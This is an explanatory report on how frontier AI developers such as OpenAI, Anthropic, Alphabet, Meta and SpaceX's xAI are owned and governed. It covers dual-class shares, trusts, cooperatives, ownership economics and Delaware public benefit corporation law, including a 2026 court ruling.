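# Cooperative, trust and stewardship ownership of frontier AI developers

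## Who owns an AI company and what accountability requires

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Such a company may belong to investors, founders, workers, customers, a trust or a foundation. Owners normally choose the directors, and directors choose the managers, so the form of ownership largely determines who can stop or replace a developer's managers. Some developers say they adopted unusual forms of ownership for this reason, and outsiders have proposed others, including cooperatives and data trusts.

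### Votes and earnings

Ownership combines control rights with a claim to residual earnings. Control rights are the powers to elect and remove directors and to approve major changes, such as a merger or a new charter. Residual earnings are what is left after the company has paid everyone it owes. In a simple company, someone with a tenth of the shares casts a tenth of the votes and collects a tenth of whatever the company pays out. Company law does not require votes and payouts to match in this way, and at most large AI developers they do not.

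Founders can keep majority control with a small holding by using share classes. A share class is a set of shares with identical rights. A company can issue one class with one vote per share, another with ten votes and a third with none, all with the same claim on profits. Founders and insiders typically get 10 or even 20 votes per share in such an arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose founders hold a fraction b of all the shares, with ten votes each, and the public holds the rest with one vote each. The founders' fraction of the vote is 10b / (1 + 9b), which exceeds one half when b exceeds 1/11, or about 9% of the shares. With twenty votes per share, they need a little under 5%.

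SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, gives some shares more votes than others. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk holds more than 82% of the vote, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). However, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) puts his economic stake at 48.4%, some of which depends on conditions not yet met.

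Voting power can be separated from earnings even further. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of its commercial company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26%, but the Foundation alone appoints the directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly once had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. At Anthropic, two special shares carry great voting power but no right to earnings, while Amazon and Google hold shares with a right to earnings and almost no votes.

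Unequal voting rights have become more common among companies listing in the United States. In 2025, 41% of American stock market listings involved more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures measure returns to shareholders, not whether anyone could restrain the founders. The gap may also exist because founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can demand extra votes.

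### Boards, directors and trustees

Shareholders rarely run a large company. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Each director owes the company a duty of care, which means becoming properly informed before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interest before the director's own. In an ordinary American company, both duties serve the shareholders. A director who wants to give up profit to reduce harm to people outside the company therefore has to argue that shareholders will gain in the long run.

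A trustee holds property, usually shares in this context, under written terms for the benefit of named people or for a stated purpose. Trustees may not use the property for their own gain. The people who elect a director can remove that director at the next election, but a trustee often faces no election, and only a court or a person named in the trust's terms can intervene.

### The structures on offer

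Cooperatives change ownership most thoroughly because they move both votes and earnings from outside investors to workers or users. In a worker cooperative, the workers own the company and normally have one vote each, however much money they put in. They share the surplus, often in proportion to their work. In a user cooperative, the customers or users own the company, again normally with one vote each, and they receive the surplus through lower prices or through refunds proportional to their purchases.

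Two other arrangements govern data and do not change who owns the developer. In a data trust, trustees manage rights over data on behalf of the people it concerns. In a data cooperative, members own the organisation, pool their data and decide together how it is used. Neither can dismiss a developer's chief executive, but both can put pressure on the developer by refusing to supply data or attaching conditions to it. How much pressure they can apply depends on how much the developer needs that particular data.

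Under steward ownership, control of a company stays with people committed to its purpose and cannot be sold for private gain. One form is the perpetual-purpose trust, which holds shares for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries and has no end date. The trust may hold only the voting rights, leaving most of the earnings to investors. An industrial foundation owns a controlling stake in a company, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does in the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. It usually also collects a good part of the earnings, which it spends on charity or reinvests in the business.

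A capped-profit company limits what investors may earn and gives everything above the limit to a nonprofit. If the cap is a hundred times the investment, someone who puts in $10 million can take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI had caps of this kind until October 2025. Since then, investors' returns have been "unlimited" (McKay, *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*). A cap limits only earnings, so a company that adopts one still has to decide who votes.

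A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Becoming a PBC changes the directors' duties but not who holds the votes or receives the earnings, so whoever could replace the directors before still can. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both PBCs but have quite different controllers, so PBC status alone is little guide to who can stop the managers.

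### Who controls the main developers

The table covers five developers based in or owned from the United States and one Chinese company, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. It is current as of early December 2026, except for the voting percentages for Alphabet and Meta, which date from 2025.

| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who has the residual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes every director | Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% (October 2025) |
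| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of seven directors; the co-founders' special share, with 50.1% of the general vote, decides the other three | Founders, staff, investors including Amazon and Google, and the public |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a little over half of the votes | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive, with about 61% of the votes | Meta's shareholders |
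| xAI, within SpaceX | Elon Musk, with more than 82% of the votes | SpaceX's shareholders, Musk's stake being 48.4% |
| Alibaba | The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, nominates up to a simple majority | Alibaba's shareholders |

xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October, Musk announced that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

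Neither workers nor customers control the board at any of the six companies. Founders hold the decisive votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and Alibaba's managers nominate most of the directors meant to supervise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic let a body set up apart from management choose most of their directors. The separation is incomplete at OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

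### Why AI makes the problem harder

Most companies can hurt people, but most of those people have some leverage over the company. Customers can take their money elsewhere, workers can leave or strike, and shareholders can sell. Much of the harm that a very capable AI system might do would fall on people with no such connection to its developer, such as the victims of a cyberattack someone carried out with the system's help. In the worst case, it would fall on everyone. Anthropic warned investors in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase Lichtenberg singled out.

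This is a particular problem for cooperatives. They move votes from investors to workers, whose pay depends on the next release, or to customers, who want the product. Either group may be more cautious than investors, but the voting rule does not ensure it. A trust or foundation can have the protection of outsiders written into its purpose, but those outsiders then depend on trustees they did not choose and cannot dismiss.

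One can reasonably argue that accountability should come from regulation and liability rather than ownership. Society doesn't usually ask a chemical plant's neighbours to buy shares in it, because it regulates the plant and lets them sue. For AI, the strength of this argument depends on how well regulators can keep up with what the companies build. Where regulators can't keep up, someone within the company's governance structure must be able to refuse to go ahead.

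Refusing to release a finished model is expensive. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. A developer with such leases owes rent whether or not it sells the model, and rivals keep selling theirs in the meantime. A general meeting of shareholders is poorly suited to this decision because Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, requires at least ten days' notice, and a developer may have to decide within days, or within hours if a model already in use turns out to be dangerous.

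### The five accountability questions

Five questions can be put to any of these structures.

1. Who can stop or replace management? These are separate powers. Replacing a chief executive is slow and drastic, while stopping a release leaves everyone in post. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. At Anthropic the trust can remove the directors it chose. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule in the company's prospectus that sends decisions about dangerous models to the board.

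2. Are they informed? Overseers mostly learn about a model from the people who built it and want to release it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its stated complaint was a lack of candour towards the board. People outside know less still. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

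3. Can they act without wrecking the company? A power that would destroy the business if anyone used it is a weak one, because managers can count on its staying unused. Altman was back four days after the dismissal, following a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Wealth tied up in the company adds to the difficulty. The OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so a decision that halved OpenAI's value would also cost the Foundation tens of billions for its charitable work.

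4. Can their power be removed? Members of a cooperative may vote to sell it, a step known as demutualisation: the conversion of a member-owned organisation into an investor-owned company. An asset lock takes away much of the temptation, since it is a legal rule that stops owners from sharing out an organisation's accumulated wealth among themselves. Trusts and foundations face other threats, such as an amended charter or new shares that dilute their votes. OpenAI's Foundation has some protection against dilution because its control rests on a special share, separate from its 26% stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that it could sell the whole stake and keep the board. Bracy, who belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI, meant this as a warning to investors. For accountability it cuts both ways, since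 a Foundation with no stake would have less to lose from halting a release and also less to lose from governing badly.

5. Who checks them? Someone has to notice if the overseers are idle, captured or wrong. For a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation, part of the answer is the state attorney general. For Anthropic's trustees it is less obvious. Frazier called reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the company's founders helped to select the first of them.

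The last two questions conflict, because every provision that makes an overseer harder to remove also protects a bad one. Founder control is the clearest case. Musk can stop any project at SpaceX, is as well informed as anyone as its chief executive, and has votes that no shareholder can take away. But nobody is in a position to check Musk. Critics cited in The Next Web (2026) noted that public shareholders would have almost no ability to challenge management or replace directors. SpaceX also plans to use Nasdaq's exemptions for a "controlled company", in which a single person or group has most of the votes. Among other things, these exemptions allow it to operate without a majority of independent directors.

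Defenders of founder control argue that a founder who cannot be dismissed can take the long view. Such a founder could indeed delay a dangerous model while shareholders pressed for its release, but could also use the same votes to release it over everyone's objections, so the outcome depends on one person's judgement.

The evidence on how other forms of ownership perform begins with economic theory, legal texts and statistical studies, followed by the histories of cooperatives and of companies under trusts or foundations. It then covers small trials with data, the AI developers' own record, and proposals that nobody has yet tried at scale.

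## What the economics of ownership predicts

Investors own most large companies, but farmers own many of the firms that market their crops, and lawyers own their law firms. Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School explained this pattern in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) and again in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006). In his theory, ownership tends to go to the group whose ownership makes the whole arrangement cheapest.

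### The cheapest owner

Hansmann called anyone who deals with a company as a supplier or customer a patron. Lenders, workers and buyers are all patrons, and nearly every company belongs to one group of them. The other groups deal with the company by contract, which leaves them open to overcharging, underpayment or deceit. Owners escape that danger because they would only be cheating themselves, but owning has costs of its own. The efficient owner is the group that brings the total of both kinds of cost to its lowest:

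total cost if group j owns = O(j) + the sum of C(i, j) over every other group i

Here O(j) is what ownership costs group j, and C(i, j) is what group i loses by contracting with a company that group j owns.

Suppose a single company buys all the grain in a district. If investors own it, ownership costs 2 and farmers lose 10 because the company can dictate the price, for a total of 12. If the farmers own it, ownership costs 4 because they have to meet and argue, and borrowing from outsiders costs another 3, for a total of 7. Farmer ownership is more efficient because the total cost is lower, even though ownership itself costs the farmers more than it costs investors.

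Customers can get a bad deal even when the seller has no monopoly. Bank of America created the VISA card and licensed it to other banks, which feared that Bank of America would exploit them once they depended on the card. Their resistance limited VISA's growth until Bank of America sold the system to them. Early in the twentieth century, farmers couldn't tell what was in the fertiliser they bought, so they set up cooperatives to make it. Investor-owned producers won back the market once farmers could judge quality, partly because of disclosure rules.

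Hansmann saw the ordinary corporation as also being a cooperative, a "capital cooperative" owned by the people who supply its capital. When people lend a firm money for decades, the firm can gamble with it or pay it out to the owners. Making the suppliers of capital the owners removes the motive to exploit them in this way.

### What owning costs

Monitoring managers is the most familiar cost of ownership. Farmers do it well because they know the trade and deal with their cooperative constantly. Employees should be good at it for the same reasons, yet they rarely own large companies, while scattered shareholders, who monitor poorly, often do. Hansmann inferred that the ability to monitor does not determine who owns a company. He argued that a vulnerable group gains a great deal from keeping others from owning the company, and much less from being able to control it. For example, policyholders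 who nominally owned a nineteenth-century life insurer had little influence over its managers, but no investors could profit by taking risks with their premiums. Ownership of this kind does not make managers accountable, because the owners can't stop or replace them.

Collective decisions seem to cost far more. Owners spend time informing themselves and building coalitions, and the vote may still go wrong. A measure that gives 51 members $1 each and costs the other 49 members $10 each will pass and leave the group $439 worse off. Such votes are rare when owners want the same thing, so similar interests keep the costs of governing low. Farm cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would be less risky. Leading law firms once divided profits strictly by age, which gave partners no financial reason to work harder but left them little to quarrel about. Investors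 have an advantage here because shares of common stock are identical and most holders want them to be worth more.

The remaining cost of ownership is bearing risk. An investor can spread savings over hundreds of companies, but a worker-owner may lose both job and savings if one firm fails. Hansmann doubted that risk matters most, because American families still own grain farms despite volatile prices and dependence on one or two crops. The philosopher Jon Elster (1989) took the problem more seriously, but pointed out that a cluster of cooperatives can offset losses at its weaker firms with gains at its successful ones. He also thought members could hire expertise they lacked, and that taking part in decisions can be rewarding because it is strenuous.

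All these rankings are inferred from which forms of ownership exist. Hansmann reasoned that where ownership is easy to reassign, costly forms should disappear and the surviving forms should be roughly efficient. Pejovich (1992), in *Why Has the Labor-Managed Firm Failed*, drew the harsher conclusion that workers must value control at less than it costs to provide, since worker-run firms would otherwise be common. Olsen (2013), in *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, challenged that inference and attributed the rarity of worker-run firms to the difficulty of founding them. Statistical studies of survival can test the two explanations, because an inefficient firm should fail quickly and a firm that is merely hard to found should not.

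### When nobody suitable can own

Some buyers badly need protection but cannot organise as owners. Donors to Oxfam, for example, are buying food for people in a distant famine and cannot check how much their money bought. If investors owned Oxfam, they could keep most of the money, and donors, expecting this, would stop giving. Donors are also too scattered, and their involvement too brief, to supervise managers themselves. Hansmann's solution is a nonprofit, which has no owners. It may earn a surplus, but the law bars it from paying that surplus to the people who control it, a rule called the nondistribution constraint, so they have less reason to cheat donors.

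The same reasoning applies to services whose quality is hard to see. A nursing home can save money by sedating its residents. Removing the profit motive weakens that temptation, but it also weakens the incentive to run the home well. The remaining motives are pride, professionalism and belief in the organisation's goals. A badly run nonprofit can also survive indefinitely without earning a return on its capital, so its survival is poor evidence that the form works.

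Hansmann also thought nonprofits could outlive their purpose. American savers in the early nineteenth century had good reason not to trust profit-seeking banks with their deposits, so nonprofit savings banks flourished. The nonprofit banks remained even after regulation and deposit insurance removed that reason.

This gives a theoretical case for nonprofit control of a frontier AI developer. People who pay for AI that "benefits humanity" are in much the same position as Oxfam's donors, because neither group can check how much benefit its money bought. By the savings-bank argument, investor control could replace nonprofit control once outsiders can measure and enforce safety. Until they can, the original reason for nonprofit control still holds, however much capital the company needs.

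An industrial foundation is a less drastic version. The foundation has no private owners, but the company it controls is an ordinary business that the foundation wants to see prosper, partly for the income. Hansmann compared the arrangement to an extreme form of outside supervisory board, and thought this might explain why Danish companies under foundations seemed to perform about as well as others. But a foundation that depends on a company's profits also has a reason not to interrupt them.

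### The horizon problem

In 1970, Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich described a difficulty that worker ownership faces over time, with Yugoslavia's self-managed firms in mind. Workers there controlled their firm and shared its income only while they worked in it, and they had no claim on reinvested money once they left.

Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 12 a year for 20 years, when money earns 5% elsewhere. A permanent owner values the payments at 12 × (1 − 1.05^−20) / 0.05, or about 150, and goes ahead. A worker who will leave in five years and cannot sell the membership counts only five payments, worth 12 × (1 − 1.05^−5) / 0.05, or about 52. That worker would do better by voting to take the 100 as wages. The worker would break even on the project only by staying about eleven years, or if it paid 23 a year.

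Borrowing can instead lead worker-owners to invest too much. Pejovich imagined a machine that costs $1,000,000 and yields $118,326 a year for 15 years. At 10% interest, those payments are worth $900,000 today, so an ordinary owner would not buy it. But a 20-year loan at 10% costs $117,460 a year, which leaves the present workers $866 a year to share. Their successors inherit five years of payments on a machine that no longer produces anything. Worker-owners of a developer that rents its computing on long leases could have the same incentive, because they would share the revenue now and leave later staff to pay the remaining rent.

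In *On some alleged 'problems' and alleged 'solutions' in the labor-managed firm literature*, Ellerman (2018) accepted that the horizon problem is real but blamed it on the Yugoslav rules. His remedy is the internal capital account, used at Mondragon, the Basque group of worker cooperatives. When the cooperative reinvests part of a member's share of the surplus, it records the sum as a debt to that member and pays it back later. In the example, the departing worker would still be owed the 100. The cooperative must then find the cash when members leave, which could be dangerous if many leave together.

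Another remedy is to let members sell their places. After five years the project still has 15 payments to come, worth about 98 in today's money. A worker who can sell the membership for its full value therefore gets 52 + 98, the same 150 as the permanent owner. Dow (2018), in *The Labor-Managed Firm in the Long Run*, also argued that the problem arises only under certain conditions. Ellerman objected that a valuable membership becomes too expensive for new workers, who then join as employees without a vote. He compared such a membership to a taxi medallion, whose owner typically hires someone else to drive.

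### Why success can end a cooperative

Ellerman's worry about employees without votes is the start of the degeneration argument, which the economist Avner Ben-Ner developed in the 1980s. According to this argument, business success may cause a cooperative to stop functioning as one.

Suppose 100 members share $15 million a year, or $150,000 each, while the going wage outside is $100,000. A new worker would add $120,000. If the worker joins as a full member, the average falls to about $149,700 and every existing member loses roughly $300. If the worker is hired as an employee at the going wage, each member gains $200. Members who think only of their pay will hire employees each time, and replace retiring members with employees too. Eventually a small group of owners employs everyone else and can sell the company for a large sum.

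Something close to this happened at Olympia Veneer, a plywood company in the American Northwest. According to *Cooperativization on the Mondragón Model As Alternative to Globalizing Capitalism*, 125 workers founded it in 1921 with $1,000 each. Its shares rose sharply in value, and it hired wage workers instead of admitting new owners. By 1954 only 23 members were left, and they sold out. The Rochdale cooperative in England, by contrast, admitted investors in 1859 to pay for a new mill. Within three years the investors had outvoted the workers and made it a conventional firm.

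In 1958, Benjamin Ward argued from similar arithmetic that if members maximise income per head, a rise in the price of their product could lead them to expel colleagues and produce less. Ellerman called this a pseudo-problem, because controlling shareholders would do the same if they could force other shareholders to sell at the old share price, and nobody expects the law to let them. Dow, whom Ellerman quotes, observed that real worker-managed firms usually keep their members in bad times and cut pay or hours instead.

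Degeneration is harder to dismiss, because hiring a non-member employee harms no existing member. The researcher Chris Cornforth, whose work the cooperative publication GEO describes, saw shared beliefs as a protection, which cooperatives can maintain through common induction, training and job rotation. All the successful cooperatives he studied rotated jobs, but that may be harder where one member designs chips and another negotiates with governments. A cooperative can also protect itself through its rules, by requiring that every worker be offered membership after a trial period or by adopting an asset lock so that members gain nothing from a sale. *The Performance of Workers Cooperatives* similarly concludes from the theories that the rules on capital ownership and profit allocation are central to a cooperative's constitution.

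These remedies conflict, however. Saleable memberships solve the horizon problem but give members a financial incentive to sell the company. A complete asset lock prevents the sale but brings back the horizon problem, because members can no longer recover what they reinvest. Internal capital accounts are the best available compromise because departing members recover their past contributions without being paid for the company's expected future profits.

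### Who would own a frontier developer

A frontier developer's need for capital favours ownership by investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing. Few workers could supply even a small part of that, and lenders without votes would worry about the company taking risks with their money. Ellerman replies that a company can rent capital without letting those who supply it govern. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since Amazon and Google invested in it with almost no votes. But they may have accepted those terms because they expected extraordinary growth, or because they also sell Anthropic computing, so a cooperative with weaker growth prospects could not count on the same terms.

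The case for staff ownership is weaker than the importance of staff suggests. In Hansmann's account, workers most need to own a company when their skills are useful only there, or when other employers can't tell how good they are. Neither is true of a well-known AI researcher with several job offers. Professional partnerships also work partly because the partners do similar jobs and need little capital, whereas a frontier developer needs a lot of capital and its staff do varied jobs. Staff can also have power without owning the company. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* reports that 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft during the company's 2023 crisis. They didn't need a majority of votes to make the board bring back the chief executive.

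A company in which every user had a vote would be hard to govern, because a student, a bank and a defence contractor want different things from a model, and most consumers would have little reason to study the company's affairs. A cooperative of large business customers is more plausible. PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers each brought in over $1 million a year. Companies that have built their products around one model are locked in much as the VISA banks were, so they have a reason to own the developer and perhaps the means. But they would chiefly want cheap, reliable service, and many of them compete with one another.

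That leaves safety, which favours a nonprofit or a purpose trust because buyers can't easily judge it. A customer can see whether the code runs but not whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Hansmann's theory only partly fits this case, because his nonprofit protects people who pay for something they can't check, and most customers of an AI developer aren't paying for the safety of strangers.

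The actual companies combine these answers. Anthropic has created special shares for its trust, its founders and its other employees. None of these shares earn anything, and the employees' class votes on a few matters. Hansmann counted people as owners only if they had both control and the residual earnings. By that standard, Anthropic's ordinary shareholders are at most very weak owners, and the company is closer to an industrial foundation than its stock market listing suggests.

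### Harm to people outside the contracts

Hansmann's sum covers only patrons. It leaves out, for example, someone whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack but who has never dealt with the AI developer involved. The efficient owner in his sense could therefore be very dangerous. A sum for society would also need a term, H(j), for the harm to outsiders when group j owns the company, and the theory provides no way to estimate it. Hansmann set accident victims aside when discussing owners' liability, though he remarked that limited liability towards them is arguably inefficient and survives because potential victims can't organise.

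Limited liability creates a large gap between the harm a company can cause and the amount its owners can lose. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company, so their expected loss is $10 billion at most. A release that should earn $20 billion therefore looks attractive to them. The calculation is the same for worker or customer owners if they also have limited liability and care only about money. Insurance would normally help, because insurers charge more for dangerous conduct. But according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), the company's prospectus warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Outsiders also bear financial risk, because an AI downturn would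 hurt people who own no AI stocks (Roosevelt Institute, *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web*, 2026).

One could give control to people whose task is to care about H(j), as OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to do. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call these people "self-appointed mission guardians". The usual criticism is that guardians do too little, since they have no incentive to pursue the mission and face pressure from founders, investors and staff who hold shares. Fried and Reiter agree, but argue that guardians may also do too much, hurting both investors and the mission.

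Fried and Reiter's precedent is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it let independent directors override the parent company to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts, divestment and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell in Israel permanently, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the dismissal of Sam Altman nearly wiped out the investors and several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors.

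Two failures are too few to establish a rule, and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. Fried and Reiter also treat losses to investors as evidence against guardians, but a guardian who rightly stops a dangerous release will often cause such losses. Their account is more persuasive on incentives, since a trustee with no money at stake has no financial reason to be reckless, but also none to work hard or avoid mistakes.

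They expect future companies to copy the "kill switch" in Anthropic's trust, which lets a large majority of stockholders remove the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers, describes it as a failsafe whose required majority rises over time. Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under either account, someone has a check on bad trustees. But the people who can use it have money in the company, so they are most likely to use it when trustees refuse something profitable, which is when outsiders need the trustees most.

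Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, doubts that any internal design can solve this. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) he drew lessons from the turmoil at OpenAI, and Board Agenda reports his conclusion that corporate innovations "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". After Anthropic's filing, he discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit, in a conversation that Frazier (2026) published as *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

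Hansmann's theory gives Tallarita's conclusion some support. Hansmann described a democratic government as a territorial consumer cooperative, owned by the people who live in its territory. It is the only owner in his scheme whose members include people who never bought anything from the developer, such as the hospital patient. But his theory also counts against government ownership, because no group of owners has more varied interests than a country's citizens. A government also leaves out the people outside its borders.

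## What the law lets people enforce

The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people their company affects, such as a patient in a hospital hit by a cyberattack, but the patient can't sue them if they fail to. Under each form of ownership, only certain people can go to court, change the rules or sell the company, and outsiders are rarely among them.

### Public benefit corporations

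Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, requires each such company to name a specific public benefit in its founding document, the certificate of incorporation. Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit, shareholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A board can therefore claim to be balancing them whether it cares about safety a little or a lot.

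Directors are also well protected. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. Suppose a board studies its safety team's warning that a model might help someone make a weapon and weighs this against $10 billion of revenue. If the directors have no conflict of interest, a court would probably side with them whether or not they release the model. PBC law therefore makes it safer for directors to be cautious but rarely requires them to be.

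Section 367 limits who can sue over the balancing duty. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. A 2% stake in a private company worth $500 billion would cost $10 billion, while the $2 million needed to sue a listed company worth $1 trillion buys only 0.0002% of its shares. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made it possible for far more people to sue, including any safety campaigners who can pool $2 million. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so investors with almost no say in elections can still sue.

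Even if plaintiffs win, the directors might not have to pay damages. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests the law requires has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Delaware companies may excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and most do. Plaintiffs would therefore mainly be seeking a court order, which they would need before the model was released.

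Shareholders may also struggle to tell whether they have grounds for complaint. A PBC must report to them on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company must publish the report or get outside certification only if its own rules require it.

Abandoning PBC status has become easier. Delaware's older statute, *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), required two-thirds of the shares to approve a conversion. According to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), the 2020 amendments lowered this to a simple majority, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* notes that the amendments also ended special appraisal rights, which had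 let shareholders who opposed a conversion demand cash for their shares at a value set by a court.

A company can set a higher threshold in its certificate. The board also has to propose the change before shareholders vote, so directors chosen by an independent trust or foundation could refuse to propose it. Without either protection, a founder with most of the votes and a friendly board can end the status without other shareholders' support.

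### The first court test

Delaware created PBCs in 2013, but no court there ruled directly on their directors' duties until 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco). The case, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. The judge took the facts from the shareholders' complaint, as courts do when deciding whether a case may go ahead.

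In January 2025 MPower was short of cash, and its loan terms required it to hold $17 million by the end of the month. Two funds that owned about a quarter of its shares and held nearly $109 million of its debt offered a rescue loan. In return they wanted the right to turn the debt into shares, eventually at $2.25 each, although the last financing round, in 2021, had valued them at $15.50. The conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company. They would also appoint seven directors and could veto the hiring and firing of managers.

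Three independent directors considered the offer. MPower's lawyer and its chief executive recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half of the stock asked for one, but the directors approved the deal without a vote.

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price for shareholders, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. Cook ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because seeking the best price is inconsistent with balancing three interests, but left open whether courts should still examine such sales more strictly than ordinary decisions.

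The shareholders still lost. They conceded that the three directors were independent and objected only that the search for a better offer had been poor. That objection concerned shareholders' money, one of the three interests, and their complaint did not allege that the directors had ignored the other two. They could then win only by showing that no sensible person would have approved the deal. Cook treated this as the test for corporate waste, which a plaintiff meets only if the company got essentially nothing in return, and MPower had got the cash it needed.

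The ruling helps a board that wants to put safety first, because it could turn down the highest bidder for an AI developer in favor of a lower bidder with a better safety record. But the ruling also helps a board that gives safety little weight, if the directors keep good records. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to show in their minutes that they considered each interest. They regard section 365(b) as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, under which courts generally don't second-guess informed directors who have no conflict.

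MPower's shareholders were fighting over the dilution of their own stakes. No Delaware court has yet ruled on a claim that directors sacrificed a PBC's public benefit to profit. The state's Supreme Court may also read the statute differently. More cases are likely, since nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are listed or plan to list, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

### Purpose trusts

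A PBC has shareholders who can sue, but a perpetual-purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and for a long time courts usually refused to enforce such trusts because of this. Charitable trusts avoided the problem because a public official could enforce them. *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* (Gary, 2025) gives the example of a trust to buy treats for schoolchildren, which a court held invalid because its purpose was kind but not charitable.

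Modern statutes fill the gap with an enforcer, whose job is to hold the trustees to the trust's purpose. Under Delaware's version, section 3556 of title 12 (reproduced by Counsel Stack), the trust's terms can name an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody is serving. Someone with an interest in the purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" isn't enough, so a citizen who fears dangerous AI probably wouldn't qualify.

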